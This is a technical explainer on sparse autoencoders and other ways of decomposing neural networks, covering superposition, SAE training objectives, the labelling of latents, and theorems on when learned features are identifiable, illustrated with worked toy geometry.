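# Can learned features be verified? Sparse autoencoders compared with other ways of decomposing neural networks

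## What is a feature, and what would it mean to verify one?

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the outputs are good, and nobody decides what any one weight is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that works backwards from the trained network to explain what it computes. Researchers usually start by splitting the network's internal numbers into parts that a person could name. The most widely used tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that rebuilds another network's internal numbers from a few active parts.

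Other researchers decompose the weights, or train the network from the start so that its parts are easier to interpret. All of these methods produce candidate features, but checking them is harder, partly because people mean different things by "feature" and by "verified".

### Neurons, directions and superposition

A network's activation at a layer is the vector of numbers it computes there for one input position (in a language model, one word or piece of a word). A neuron is a single entry of that vector, at a layer where the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately. Networks would be easier to interpret if every neuron stood for one thing, and some neurons do. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of curve detectors in the image classifier InceptionV1. In large language models such neurons seem to be rare, and many neurons respond to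 several unrelated things.

So researchers look for directions instead. A feature usually means a property of the input that the network represents. According to the linear representation hypothesis, the network represents each feature as a direction in activation space. If feature i has direction wᵢ and is present in amount xᵢ, the activation is the sum x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … In word vectors, for example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

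So the word "feature" is still loosely defined. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and did not commit to any. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, requires a direction that has roughly one meaning, plays a causal role in the network and is atomic. The last condition matters because a blend of two genuine features can meet the first two.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls the hypothesis "not one hypothesis but a family". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counted 612 papers that had used the term by December 2025, a large share of which assumed the hypothesis to justify a linear method. In its strong form, every feature that a network uses is a direction. The post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* adds a claim that people often want from the strong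 form, that any mechanism can be usefully broken down into such directions. One counterexample to the strong form comes from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2025), which found that language models represent the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak form says only that some features are directions, so finding features that aren't directions can't refute it.

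Lee and colleagues propose stating the claim for one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset at a time, which seems right. Their best illustration is a network trained on records of the board game Othello. A linear readout of its activations could tell black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. When researchers changed only the feature, asking about "my" stones and "your" stones instead, accuracy rose to 99%.

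Treating features as directions also explains why some neurons respond to several unrelated things, if a network has more features than dimensions. The directions then can't all be at right angles, so they overlap, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in tiny networks trained to compress a list of feature values into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct the list. When most features were active most of the time, the network kept only the most important ones, one per dimension. When features were rarely active, it stored extra ones at overlapping angles. This overlap causes interference, because one active feature looks like slight activity in others. Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

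### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest interesting case has three features and two dimensions. Put the features at

- w₁ = (1, 0)
- w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2)
- w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

These are three arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart. Elhage and colleagues identify this triangle as the best arrangement when the three features are equally important and equally rare. The dot product of any two arrows is −1/2.

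To read off how much of a feature is present, take the dot product of the activation with that feature's arrow and replace a negative result by zero. Suppose only feature 1 is active, in amount 1. The dot products are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0, exactly right. Now switch on feature 2 as well. The activation becomes (1/2, √3/2) and the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and 0: the right features at half their strength. With all three active in amount 1, the activation is

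(1 − 1/2 − 1/2, 0 + √3/2 − √3/2) = (0, 0).

The three features cancel out, so an input with all three is indistinguishable at this layer from an input with none. More generally, adding an equal amount of all three features to any input doesn't change the activation, which means each activation has infinitely many explanations.

Choosing one explanation requires assumptions that the activation itself doesn't supply. If amounts are never negative and at least one feature is always off, the explanation is unique. If amounts can be negative, (1/2, √3/2) can also be explained as feature 3 in amount −1, which is sparser than features 1 and 2 together. This example takes the three arrows as known, and a method that must also find the arrows has far more possible answers. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies,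 makes the general point that neither the linear representation hypothesis nor superposition guarantees that a learned dictionary (the full set of directions a method finds) is the intended one. A dictionary is identifiable when the data and the training objective determine it uniquely, up to reordering and rescaling.

### When to find the parts, and what to take apart

A network's parts can be found after training or built in from the start. Elhage and colleagues described both options in 2022, along with mixtures of the two. A post-hoc decomposition leaves the trained model frozen and searches it for directions. SAEs work this way, as do transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that imitate what a layer does to its input. This doesn't affect the model's performance, but the model wasn't trained to be readable. Jointly learned components are part of the model's own computation and train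 along with it. Examples include networks with mostly zero weights, networks whose arithmetic suits algebraic analysis, and models that route their output through named concepts. Building components in this way may make the model perform worse. In the toy networks, a simple penalty on activity removes superposition but makes the network worse at its task. Elhage and colleagues expected a large drop in performance in language models, where superposition in effect makes the model bigger.

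The other choice is whether to decompose activations or weights, which affects whether the parts describe the model or only its data. An activation is a transformed piece of data, so it carries patterns from the data whether or not the network uses them. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025) gives the example of a model that treats its two input numbers as independent, although the pairs in the data always fall on a complicated curve. Anyone who studies the activations will find the curve and may think it important, but nothing in the model depends on it.

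Their other example is closer to practice. Suppose a network represents colour (red or blue) and shape (square or circle), and later layers read the two separately. An SAE's latents are its hidden units, which are its candidates for features. If an SAE has four latents, for "red square", "blue square", "red circle" and "blue circle", it can describe each object with one active latent, whereas describing colour and shape separately takes two. Rewarding sparsity therefore favours the four combinations, and each will have a sensible label. The triangle shows the same effect. If features 1 and 2 nearly always occur together in equal amounts, a single direction at (1/2, √3/2) accounts for both. Till argues that SAEs may use their capacity on common combinations and miss rare features.

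Apollo Research conceded in the discussion that SAEs don't always merge features. For example, if three colours and three shapes could be active at once, the merged description would need nine active latents and the separate one only six. Apollo Research claims only that we can't tell from one layer's activations which description the rest of the network relies on. One commenter replied that a layer's activation still contains everything the model needs for its prediction, and so is a good place to start. Both can be true, but information about how the network uses those activations has to come from other layers or from the weights, which, as Apollo Research put it, are the model. Most people began with activations because weights are far more numerous.

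The latents an SAE learns depend on its training dataset as well as on the model. The post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* imagines a language model that never saw Wikipedia in training. An SAE trained on that model's activations on Wikipedia pages would probably learn a latent for Wikipedia's citation style. The post would not count this latent as a feature of the model, because the model had no reason to dedicate a direction to it.

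### Circuits and ablation

Researchers have to interfere with a network to learn what it uses. In ablation, they remove a part, or replace its value with a constant or an average, and compare the output with the original. They use ablation mainly to test circuits, which are subsets of the model's parts and connections thought to produce a given behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject.

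Superposition complicates even this simple operation. In the triangle, the obvious way to ablate feature 1 is to delete everything along its arrow, which sets the first coordinate to zero. If only feature 2 is active, this changes (−1/2, √3/2) to (0, √3/2), and the reading for feature 2 falls from 1 to 3/4. Subtracting only feature 1's own contribution, x₁w₁, avoids this problem but requires knowing the true value of x₁.

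SAEs add another difficulty because they never reconstruct an activation perfectly. Replacing an activation with an edited reconstruction changes the chosen latent, but also discards whatever the SAE failed to capture. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe how to keep this missing part by adding to the original activation only the change that the edit makes to the reconstruction.

Even a clean ablation can mislead. If the network computes the same thing by two routes, removing one may change nothing, so a feature that the network uses can look unused. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed that the opposite error is also possible, because an intervention can succeed by opening a route that the network does not normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues reduce the argument to an example with three coordinates. Input A gives the activation (2, 0,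 1), input B gives (0, 0, 0), and the output is the second coordinate plus the third. The output is therefore 1 for A and 0 for B, and the difference comes entirely from the third coordinate. Copying A's component along the direction (1, 1, 0) into B changes B's activation to (1, 1, 0) and raises its output to 1, matching A's. By the usual standard the intervention succeeded, but it did not change the third coordinate. It took information from the first coordinate, which later layers ignore, and wrote it into the second, which was zero for both inputs.

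### Five claims under one word

Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four claims about SAE features, which they call recoverability, semantic interpretability, mechanistic faithfulness and behavioural utility. A fifth comes from formal verification, which uses software or hand proofs to establish properties of a network.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverability | The method found the true underlying features | Comparison with a known answer, as in synthetic data |
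| Semantic interpretability | The label predicts when the latent is active, or what it does | Correct predictions on unseen inputs, near misses included |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The unmodified network uses the part in the stated way | Controlled interventions, plus tests of other routes |
| Behavioural utility | The part helps with some task | Comparison with simpler methods given the same information |
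| Certificate | A property holds for every input in a stated set | A proof |

No line of the table implies another. "Red square" is an accurate label for a latent even if the network only uses colour and shape separately. The edit in the three-coordinate example would be useful for controlling the output, but it would be wrong to treat it as an explanation of where the output comes from. Usefulness also depends on the researchers' goal. One group removes language identity from text representations so that a search in French can find a German page, while another strengthens it to make a model answer in a chosen language.

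Recoverability is the claim people most want to establish, but it is also the one they can test least often, because nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model. Synthetic data comes with such a list. For real models there is only indirect evidence, and it's easy to accept a good label in place of that evidence.

Unlike the other four, a certificate does not rely on sampling. For the triangle, we can certify that all three readings are exactly right whenever at most one feature is active, in any non-negative amount. The dot-product calculation proves this for infinitely many inputs. The statement is false if the set also includes inputs with two active features. The certificate also doesn't establish what feature 1 means or whether any later layer uses it.

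### Composition

Explaining each part of a network is not enough to explain the whole network. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) gives the example of a medical model in which one part computes a risk from age and another computes a risk from blood pressure. Someone who understands both parts exactly still doesn't know whether the model adds the two risks or multiplies them. How the parts combine needs a separate explanation, backed by its own evidence.

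Explanations compose when explanations of the parts can be combined into an explanation of the whole with known error. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) includes this error in a formal account and lets the interpreter choose how to measure it, so an explanation is faithful only relative to the chosen measure.

Suppose a later layer adds up the three readings from the triangle. If we explain each reading as "this returns the amount of feature i" and the addition as "this adds", the output should be the total amount of feature present. With one feature active in amount 1, the output is 1, as predicted. With two features each active in amount 1, it is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 instead of the predicted 2, and with all three it is 0 instead of 3. The reading for feature 1 falls short by x₁ or by (x₂ + x₃)/2, whichever is smaller. If amounts lie between 0 and 1, no single reading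 is off by more than 1, but the shortfalls add, so the sum can be off by 3.

In a real network, such errors pass through many layers, and researchers don't start with a formula for them. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider weights that reflect this kind of overlap a central obstacle to explaining a model in general, rather than its behaviour on one example. Their group took up attribution graphs, which trace how a model arrives at its output for a single input, mainly to avoid these weights.

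## How does a sparse autoencoder find features in a frozen model?

An SAE addresses the problem in the triangle example, but without being given the three arrows. Training starts from a large collection of activations and has to produce both a set of directions and a rule for calculating how much of each direction an activation contains.

Researchers first run text through the trained model and record the activation at one place in the model for every token (a word or piece of a word). A common choice is the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a language model reads from and adds to. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) recorded 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model, then trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on them.

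### Encoding, decoding and the loss

Write h for the activation, a list of n numbers, and m for the number of latents, which is usually several times n or more. The SAE makes two calculations:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The symbols have these meanings:

- W_enc is the encoder matrix, with one row of n numbers per latent, and b_enc is a list of m constants.
- σ is an activation function that sets most of its inputs to zero.
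- f is the list of m latent values, none of them negative.
- W_dec is the decoder matrix. Its columns d₁, …, d_m are the learned directions, so they make up the dictionary. b_dec is a list of n constants.
- ĥ is the reconstruction, equal to b_dec + f₁d₁ + … + f_m d_m.

Training adjusts the two matrices and the two lists of constants to reduce a loss, averaged over all the recorded activations:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(f)

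The first term is the squared length of the difference between the activation and its reconstruction. The penalty S(f) grows as more latents become active, and λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Without the penalty, an SAE with enough latents could copy each entry of h, using one latent for its positive values and another for its negative values.

This loss does not include the model's output. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because a latent's effects on the output can then serve as an independent check.

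### The triangle as an autoencoder

If training has perfectly recovered the three arrows from the earlier example, w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2) and w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2), we can use them as both the rows of the encoder and the columns of the decoder. We set the constants to zero and let σ be ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) also uses the same vectors for the encoder and decoder.

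The latent values are then the readings calculated earlier. When only feature 1 is active, in amount 1, f is (1, 0, 0) and the decoder returns (1, 0), which equals h.

With features 1 and 2 both active in amount 1, h is (1/2, √3/2) and f is (1/2, 1/2, 0). The decoder returns

½w₁ + ½w₂ = (1/4, √3/4),

which is exactly half of h. The SAE has picked the right two features and left half of the activation as error. A score based on squared error would look better than that, since the squared length of the error is only a quarter of the squared length of h.

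Changing the weights can't fix this if each feature has only one latent. Suppose latent 1 computes u·h + c for some vector u and constant c. To return the true amount x₁ whenever features 1 and 2 are active, it needs c = 0, u·w₁ = 1 and u·w₂ = 0. To do the same for features 1 and 3, it also needs u·w₃ = 0. But the three arrows add up to zero, so u·w₁ would have to be 0, not 1. Replacing ReLU with one of the alternatives below doesn't help either, because they all either pass a latent's value through unchanged or set it to zero, as Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

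Given the arrows, a slower method could do better by searching separately for the best non-negative amounts for each activation. With a small sparsity penalty, it would get very close to 1 and 1. Bricken and colleagues tried several classic methods of this kind, known as dictionary learning, but chose the SAE because it scales to billions of activations and because they worried that stronger methods might recover features that the model itself can't access. An SAE's encoder is about as powerful as one of the model's own layers, so a later layer that reads features in one step may also read feature 1 at half strength. This argument for the SAE is reasonable, but it depends on a guess about how later layers read features.

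### Choosing which latents stay active

What we would like to penalise is the number of active latents, called the L0 norm. This number changes in jumps, so gradient-based training can't reduce it directly. Early SAEs for language models therefore used the L1 norm, the sum f₁ + … + f_m. The trouble is that the L1 norm also penalises large values. Suppose feature 1 is active in amount 1 and the SAE reports it as a. The loss is then

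(1 − a)² + λa,

which is smallest at a = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2 the SAE does best by reporting 0.9, although the direction is right and nothing interferes. This error is called shrinkage.

The L1 penalty can also fall without the latents becoming any sparser. Halving every latent value and doubling the length of every decoder direction halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of each direction at 1. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, instead multiplied each latent's value by the length of its direction inside the penalty.

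JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold θ:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z is above θ, and 0 otherwise.

A threshold helps when interference makes a latent slightly positive even though its feature is absent. Suppose these false readings go up to 0.3, while a true reading is 1. ReLU can remove the false readings only if the latent's constant in b_enc drops by 0.3, which also lowers the true reading to 0.7. A threshold of 0.3 removes them and leaves the true reading at 1.

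*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) combined this function with a penalty on the L0 norm itself. A tiny change in θ has no effect on most individual activations, so the ordinary gradient for θ is zero. But the average loss over many activations does change smoothly with θ, and training estimates its slope from the values close to the threshold. In effect, training raises a threshold when the latents this would switch off each reduce the reconstruction error by less than λ. On Google's Gemma 2 9B model, the reconstructions were at least as good as those of the TopK method at the same sparsity.

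TopK drops the penalty. It keeps the k largest latent values for each activation and sets the rest to zero, so researchers choose the number of active latents instead of searching for a λ that produces it. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used TopK to train an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. Some latents stop activating during training and never recover. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died this way in their tests. To prevent this, they started the encoder as a transposed copy of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. With both changes, only 7% of latents in the largest SAE were dead.

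Using a fixed k makes sense only if every token needs the same number of features, which seems unlikely. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) apply the limit to a whole batch instead, keeping the B × k largest values across B activations. Some activations then used a single latent and others more than 80. Outside training there is no batch to compare with, so they use one threshold for all latents, estimated by averaging the smallest value kept in each of many batches. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both models they tried. On Gemma 2 2B, it also had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every sparsity level, but it did less damage to the model's predictions only at the sparsest level.

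Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian nesting dolls, change the reconstruction term. The researcher picks a series of sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < m, and the loss becomes

L = ‖h − ĥ₁‖² + ‖h − ĥ₂‖² + …,

where ĥ₁ uses only the first m₁ latents, ĥ₂ only the first m₂, and so on. An auxiliary term against dead latents can be added as before. The first latents have to reconstruct the activation as well as they can on their own, which favours general features such as "punctuation mark". Later ones can specialise in commas or question marks.

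Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues designed the nested SAE in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) to reduce splitting, where specialised latents replace a general one, and absorption, where the general latent stops responding to cases that a specialised one covers. In a small model trained on children's stories, a latent for female words stopped responding to "Lily" once a larger SAE had a separate latent for that name. The nested SAE reconstructs the model's activations slightly less accurately than a standard one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting also doesn't guarantee that two training runs will find the same features.

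### What holds by construction

Define the error as e = h − ĥ. Then

h = ĥ + e

for every activation, and putting ĥ + e back into the model leaves its output exactly as it was. This is certain, but only because of how e is defined. It would be just as true of a dictionary of random directions, so it tells us nothing about what a latent means or whether the model uses it.

A small reconstruction error doesn't settle these questions either. When the three features in the triangle cancel out, every latent is zero and the reconstruction is perfect, although the SAE has missed all three. A dictionary with the four directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) can reconstruct every activation in the plane exactly with at most two latents. Its reconstruction error is lower than the correct dictionary's, even though only its first direction is a feature.

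Sparsity can favour the right dictionary over the wrong one. Feature 2 on its own has an L1 norm of 1 in the right dictionary and about 1.37 in the wrong one, so an SAE trained mostly on features that occur singly would favour the right one. But pushing sparsity to the limit brings back the problem. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide dictionary could give each activation its own latent and reconstruct everything with one active latent, while revealing no structure. Theorems about recovering features therefore need further assumptions, for instance about how often features occur together.

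In real models the error can be sizeable. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% in e.

How much that harms the model's predictions depends a lot on the measure. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their 16-million-latent SAE. One common score takes the damage done by setting the activations to zero and measures how much of it the SAE avoids. The SAE scored 98.2%, but zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues preferred a measure based on training compute. With the reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a language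 model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The second figure seems much more informative, since it compares the SAE with a working model.

### Labelling the latents

Training produces numbered latents without names. Nobody can read the examples for millions of them, so researchers have another language model write the labels. Cunningham and colleagues used a procedure from OpenAI:

1. Collect passages in which the latent is active, with its value at each token.
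2. Ask a language model to describe in words what the latent responds to.
3. Give the model this description with other passages, and ask it to predict the latent's value at each token.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the actual values.

The correlation is the label's score. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the latent's activation, and a score near 0 means the label doesn't help predict it.

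GPT-4 labeled the first five latents of one SAE, which were in arbitrary order. Its labels included "legal terms and court case references" (which scored 0.19), words beginning with "w" (0.55), and "actions performed by a subject or object" (−0.11). In the early layers, SAE latents still had a much higher average score than single neurons or random directions. The advantage shrank in later layers and nearly vanished in the last, perhaps because latents there are easier to describe by their effect on the output than by the text that activates them.

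Researchers can also use that effect to label a latent. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that takes the dot product of the latent's decoder direction with the vector the model uses to produce each word in its vocabulary. The latent most directly promotes the words with the highest results. Comparing these words with the passages that activate the latent is a useful check, because a latent can respond to one thing and promote another.

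Scores of either kind depend on the test passages. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label that covers every use of "stop" can still get a high score, because it predicts the true activations and the test gives too little weight to its false positives. This problem gets worse in larger SAEs as latents become more specific.

Templeton and colleagues tested a narrower question, whether the text fits a latent's label when the latent is active. They had Claude 3 Opus grade about 1,000 activations for each of several latents, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Text that strongly activated a latent fit its label closely, but the bridge latent also activated weakly on other bridges and monuments. They had picked these latents because their meanings were straightforward, so the result shows that clear latents exist but not how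 common they are.

### From sparse coding to public dictionaries

The idea of explaining data with a few active elements from a large set comes from neuroscience. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 1997 paper by Bruno Olshausen and David Field, who studied sparse coding as a possible account of how the visual cortex represents images. Machine learning researchers later trained SAEs directly on images. *Position* (2025), a paper on SAEs as tools for discovery, reports that these SAEs learned interpretable features such as edges. The TopK rule comes from work by Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey in the same period.

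In 2023, Cunningham et al. and Bricken et al. applied SAEs to small language models. It was unclear whether the method would work on large models until Templeton et al. published their results on Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024. Many of the SAEs' latents responded to the same concept in several languages, and some responded to images although the SAEs were trained only on text. Others responded to deception or to security flaws in code. Templeton et al. warned against concluding much from the existence of these latents, since a model can represent lying without lying.

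Laboratories now also distribute trained dictionaries, so other researchers don't have to train their own. *Gemma Scope* (2024) covered Google's Gemma 2 models. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen-Scope in May 2026, presenting sparse features as tools for developing language models. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites SAEs from both newer collections. One, for a small Qwen3 model, is labelled with a width of 32K and an L0 of 100, meaning it has roughly 32,000 latents with about 100 active at a time. A laboratory can publish such a dictionary without relying on it for decisions such as whether a model is safe to release.

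The newer collections also go beyond SAEs: *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) took its transcoders for Gemma 3 from Gemma Scope 2.

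## When can a sparse autoencoder be proved to find the right features?

Mathematicians studied a version of this question long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. Suppose each data point is a weighted sum of a few directions from a hidden list. The classical result is that we can work out the list from the data alone, apart from the order and length of the directions, if each data point uses few enough of them, the directions are far enough apart, and the data contain enough different combinations with varied weights.

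Directions are far enough apart if no group of 2k of them can cancel out, where k is the most directions that an explanation of an activation can use. The difference between two explanations of the same activation involves at most 2k directions, and these would have to cancel out. So an activation can't have two explanations.

The triangle of three arrows shows why sparsity matters. If only one feature is active at a time, the activations lie along three rays, and any dictionary that reconstructs each activation from one direction must contain those three arrows. If two features can be active at once, the activations fill the plane. Rotating the triangle by any angle then gives another dictionary that reconstructs every activation from at most two arrows, so sparsity no longer identifies the true features.

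*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) considers a million features with 100 active at a time. A method that searches for the sparsest explanation needs about 920 dimensions, while a linear readout of each feature needs about 20,000. A typical language model has around 4,096. The estimates of 920 and 20,000 are rough because they come from formulas whose unknown constants were set to 1.

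The classical theory concerns the best possible dictionary. SAEs need separate theorems because an SAE has only a one-step encoder and its training may stop at a poor solution.

### When features almost never meet

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse a simple SAE whose encoder and decoder share weights, with no bias terms or sparsity penalty. They assume that the features are independent, that each is inactive with probability S, and that no two feature directions have a positive dot product.

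As S approaches 1, the true directions minimise the loss and the latents give the true amount of each feature. If the SAE also has exactly as many latents as there are features, this solution is unique apart from reordering. This is because nearly every nonzero activation contains a single feature when S is near 1, and the readings for a single feature are exact, as in the triangle.

The condition on the number of latents is restrictive. If the SAE in the triangle example has a fourth latent, the wrong dictionary from earlier, with directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), also reaches zero loss. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, and researchers usually choose a large number of latents to be safe. The condition on dot products is also strict. A d-dimensional space can contain at most 2d directions if no two have a positive dot product, so a layer with 4,096 dimensions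 could hold at most 8,192 such features, whereas SAEs for large models have had millions of latents.

When features are active together, the readings shrink or vanish, as they did in the triangle. Cui and colleagues show that this can also change which feature looks strongest. In their example, two features point in opposite directions with amounts 1.0 and 0.8, and a third, at right angles to them, has amount 0.5. The readings are 0.2, 0 and 0.5, so the weakest feature looks like the strongest.

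They also state that the true directions stay optimal at any level of sparsity if they form a polygon. For the triangle, this claim needs a further condition, because the four-direction SAE meets all the requirements and has a lower loss than the true directions if features are ever active together.

### When any given pair rarely meets

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) allows several features to be active together. It assumes that each activation contains at most a fixed number of features, in non-negative amounts, that the feature directions are nearly at right angles, and that each feature is reasonably strong on average when it is present. The most demanding condition is that, among the activations that contain one feature, the share that also contains any particular other feature must be far below 1/√n, where n is the number of features. The value of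 1/√n is about 6% for 256 features and 0.1% for a million.

Any two dictionaries that meet these conditions and reproduce the same data must have nearly the same directions, up to order and length, with an error that approaches zero as n grows. The one exception is that a dictionary may split a feature into several pieces that add up to it. The theorem doesn't require knowing n in advance. In a simulation with 256 features in 48 dimensions, the share of features recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√n.

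This theorem is about what the data determine, not about the result of training. Chen and colleagues propose a training rule that adjusts each latent's constant until the latent is active on a chosen share of inputs. Their proof covers a simplified version in which the true directions are random, the constants are fixed, training changes only the weights, and the latents don't affect one another. If the features are also common and strong enough, then with high probability every feature gets its own latent, which points almost exactly along the feature's direction.

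The cost is the number of latents, which must be at least roughly

n × (1/p)^(1/h²),

where h is a level of strength that the feature reaches reasonably often. For 384 features, p = 1% and three equally strong features per activation, h² is 1/3 and the formula gives 384 million latents. In simulations the latents did affect one another, and three times as many latents as features were enough. A latent that has learned a feature removes it from the error, so other latents don't learn it again. Real training may therefore work far better than the theorem suggests, but then the theorem isn't what justifies trusting it. The version that Chen and colleagues ran on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B also goes beyond the proof.

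### Zero loss without a true feature

Tang and colleagues examine what can go wrong even if features almost always occur alone. They leave out the constants and the sparsity penalty, and approximate the loss by adding up the errors on each feature by itself. This approximate loss is zero exactly when the SAE perfectly reconstructs each feature on its own, which it can do in many ways if it has more latents than there are features.

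For instance, if the four directions at right angles are turned by 45 degrees, none of them lies along any arrow of the triangle. Yet together they reconstruct all three arrows exactly, using two active latents for each. An L1 penalty would count against this dictionary, but a TopK rule with k = 2 would not.

Training may also stop before the loss reaches zero. Tang and colleagues give an example with two features, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which occur one at a time with value 1. The SAE has two latents and keeps only the larger. Suppose latent 1 computes h₁ + h₂ and has the decoder direction (1/2, 1/2), while latent 2 is dead because all its weights are zero. Latent 1 then has the value 1 for both features, so the SAE reconstructs both as (1/2, 1/2). The squared error is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 for each feature, so the total loss is 1.

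Changing only the decoder can't lower it. Latent 1 has the same value for both features, so the decoder must return the same point v for both, and

‖(1, 0) − v‖² + ‖(0, 1) − v‖²

is smallest at the midpoint, where v already is. Changing only the encoder doesn't help either. Every reconstruction is then a × (1/2, 1/2) for some number a, with squared error

(1 − a/2)² + (a/2)² = 1 − a + a²/2,

which is smallest at a = 1. Yet an SAE with one latent for each feature has zero loss.

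Tang and colleagues call such a point a spurious partial minimum. They prove that if an encoder can divide the features among the latents so that some latent responds to two or more, that division has a spurious partial minimum. Training changes the encoder and decoder together, so it may escape a partial minimum. In this example, small joint changes don't lower the loss, because latent 2 still loses to latent 1 and one latent can't bring the loss below 1. A common remedy is to restart dead latents with new weights. When Tang and colleagues did this on the language model Llama 3.1 8B, the final loss was lower.

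Feature anchoring, the remedy proposed in the same paper, adds a penalty that pulls some of the latents towards directions already known to be features. In a test on synthetic data with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, a TopK SAE with 16,000 latents recovered 84.9% of the features without anchors. With anchors, it recovered 87.6% of the features not used as anchors. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs recovered none by the same standard, with or without anchors. Each feature was active 1% of the time, so about ten were active at once. With that many active, the approximate loss used in the theorems has not been proved to be a valid substitute for the real one.

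For a real model, somebody has to supply the anchors. For CLIP, a model of images and text, Tang and colleagues used the average activation for each of 30 image classes as anchors, and recovery rose from zero to about 24%. But they also measured recovery against class averages, so the result shows that anchoring pulls an SAE towards those averages, not whether CLIP itself uses those directions.

### Why hierarchies cause absorption

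Splitting and absorption can lower a sparse loss, so they can occur even when training succeeds. Suppose a network represents "dog" by the unit vector p and "border collie" by a perpendicular unit vector c. Every border collie is a dog, so a border collie gives the activation p + c and any other dog gives p.

| Dictionary | Other dogs | Border collies | L1 norm for a border collie |
|---|---|---|---|
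| p and c | one active latent | two active latents | 2 |
| p and p + c | one active latent | one active latent | √2, about 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, and the second is sparser. A one-step encoder can also compute the second dictionary's latents. The first latent, (p − c)·h, is 1 for other dogs and 0 for border collies, and the second, c·h, is the reverse. The first latent will look like a "dog" latent in nearly every example, but it stays off for border collies because the second latent has absorbed them.

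This depends on the hierarchy. If border collies could occur without dogs, the activation would sometimes be c alone, which the second dictionary could produce only with a negative amount of p. Every border collie is a dog, so that case never arises and the sparser dictionary loses no accuracy.

The theorem from Chen and colleagues permits splitting, here into a separate latent for each breed, because the pieces still add up to the feature. It doesn't permit absorption, because no positive mixture of p and p + c gives c. Absorption in a hierarchy doesn't contradict the theorem, whose condition on pairs excludes hierarchies, since border collies always co-occur with dogs.

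Tang and colleagues prove a related result about hierarchies in which a parent concept is active exactly when one of its sub-concepts is. If an encoder can group each parent's sub-concepts under one latent, then another encoder can move at least one sub-concept to its own latent. This second arrangement can also be a partial minimum, so absorption is possible, and the sparsity calculation explains why training would favour it. Better optimisation of the same loss would therefore not remove absorption, which is a reason to change the loss, as Matryoshka SAEs do.

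### What a one-step encoder misses

When two features in the triangle are both active at 1, the SAE's encoder outputs 1/2 for each. If we subtract the reconstruction, half the original activation remains. Applying the encoder to this remainder gives 1/4 for each feature, which raises each total to 3/4. Another round raises the totals to 7/8, and with more rounds they approach 1.

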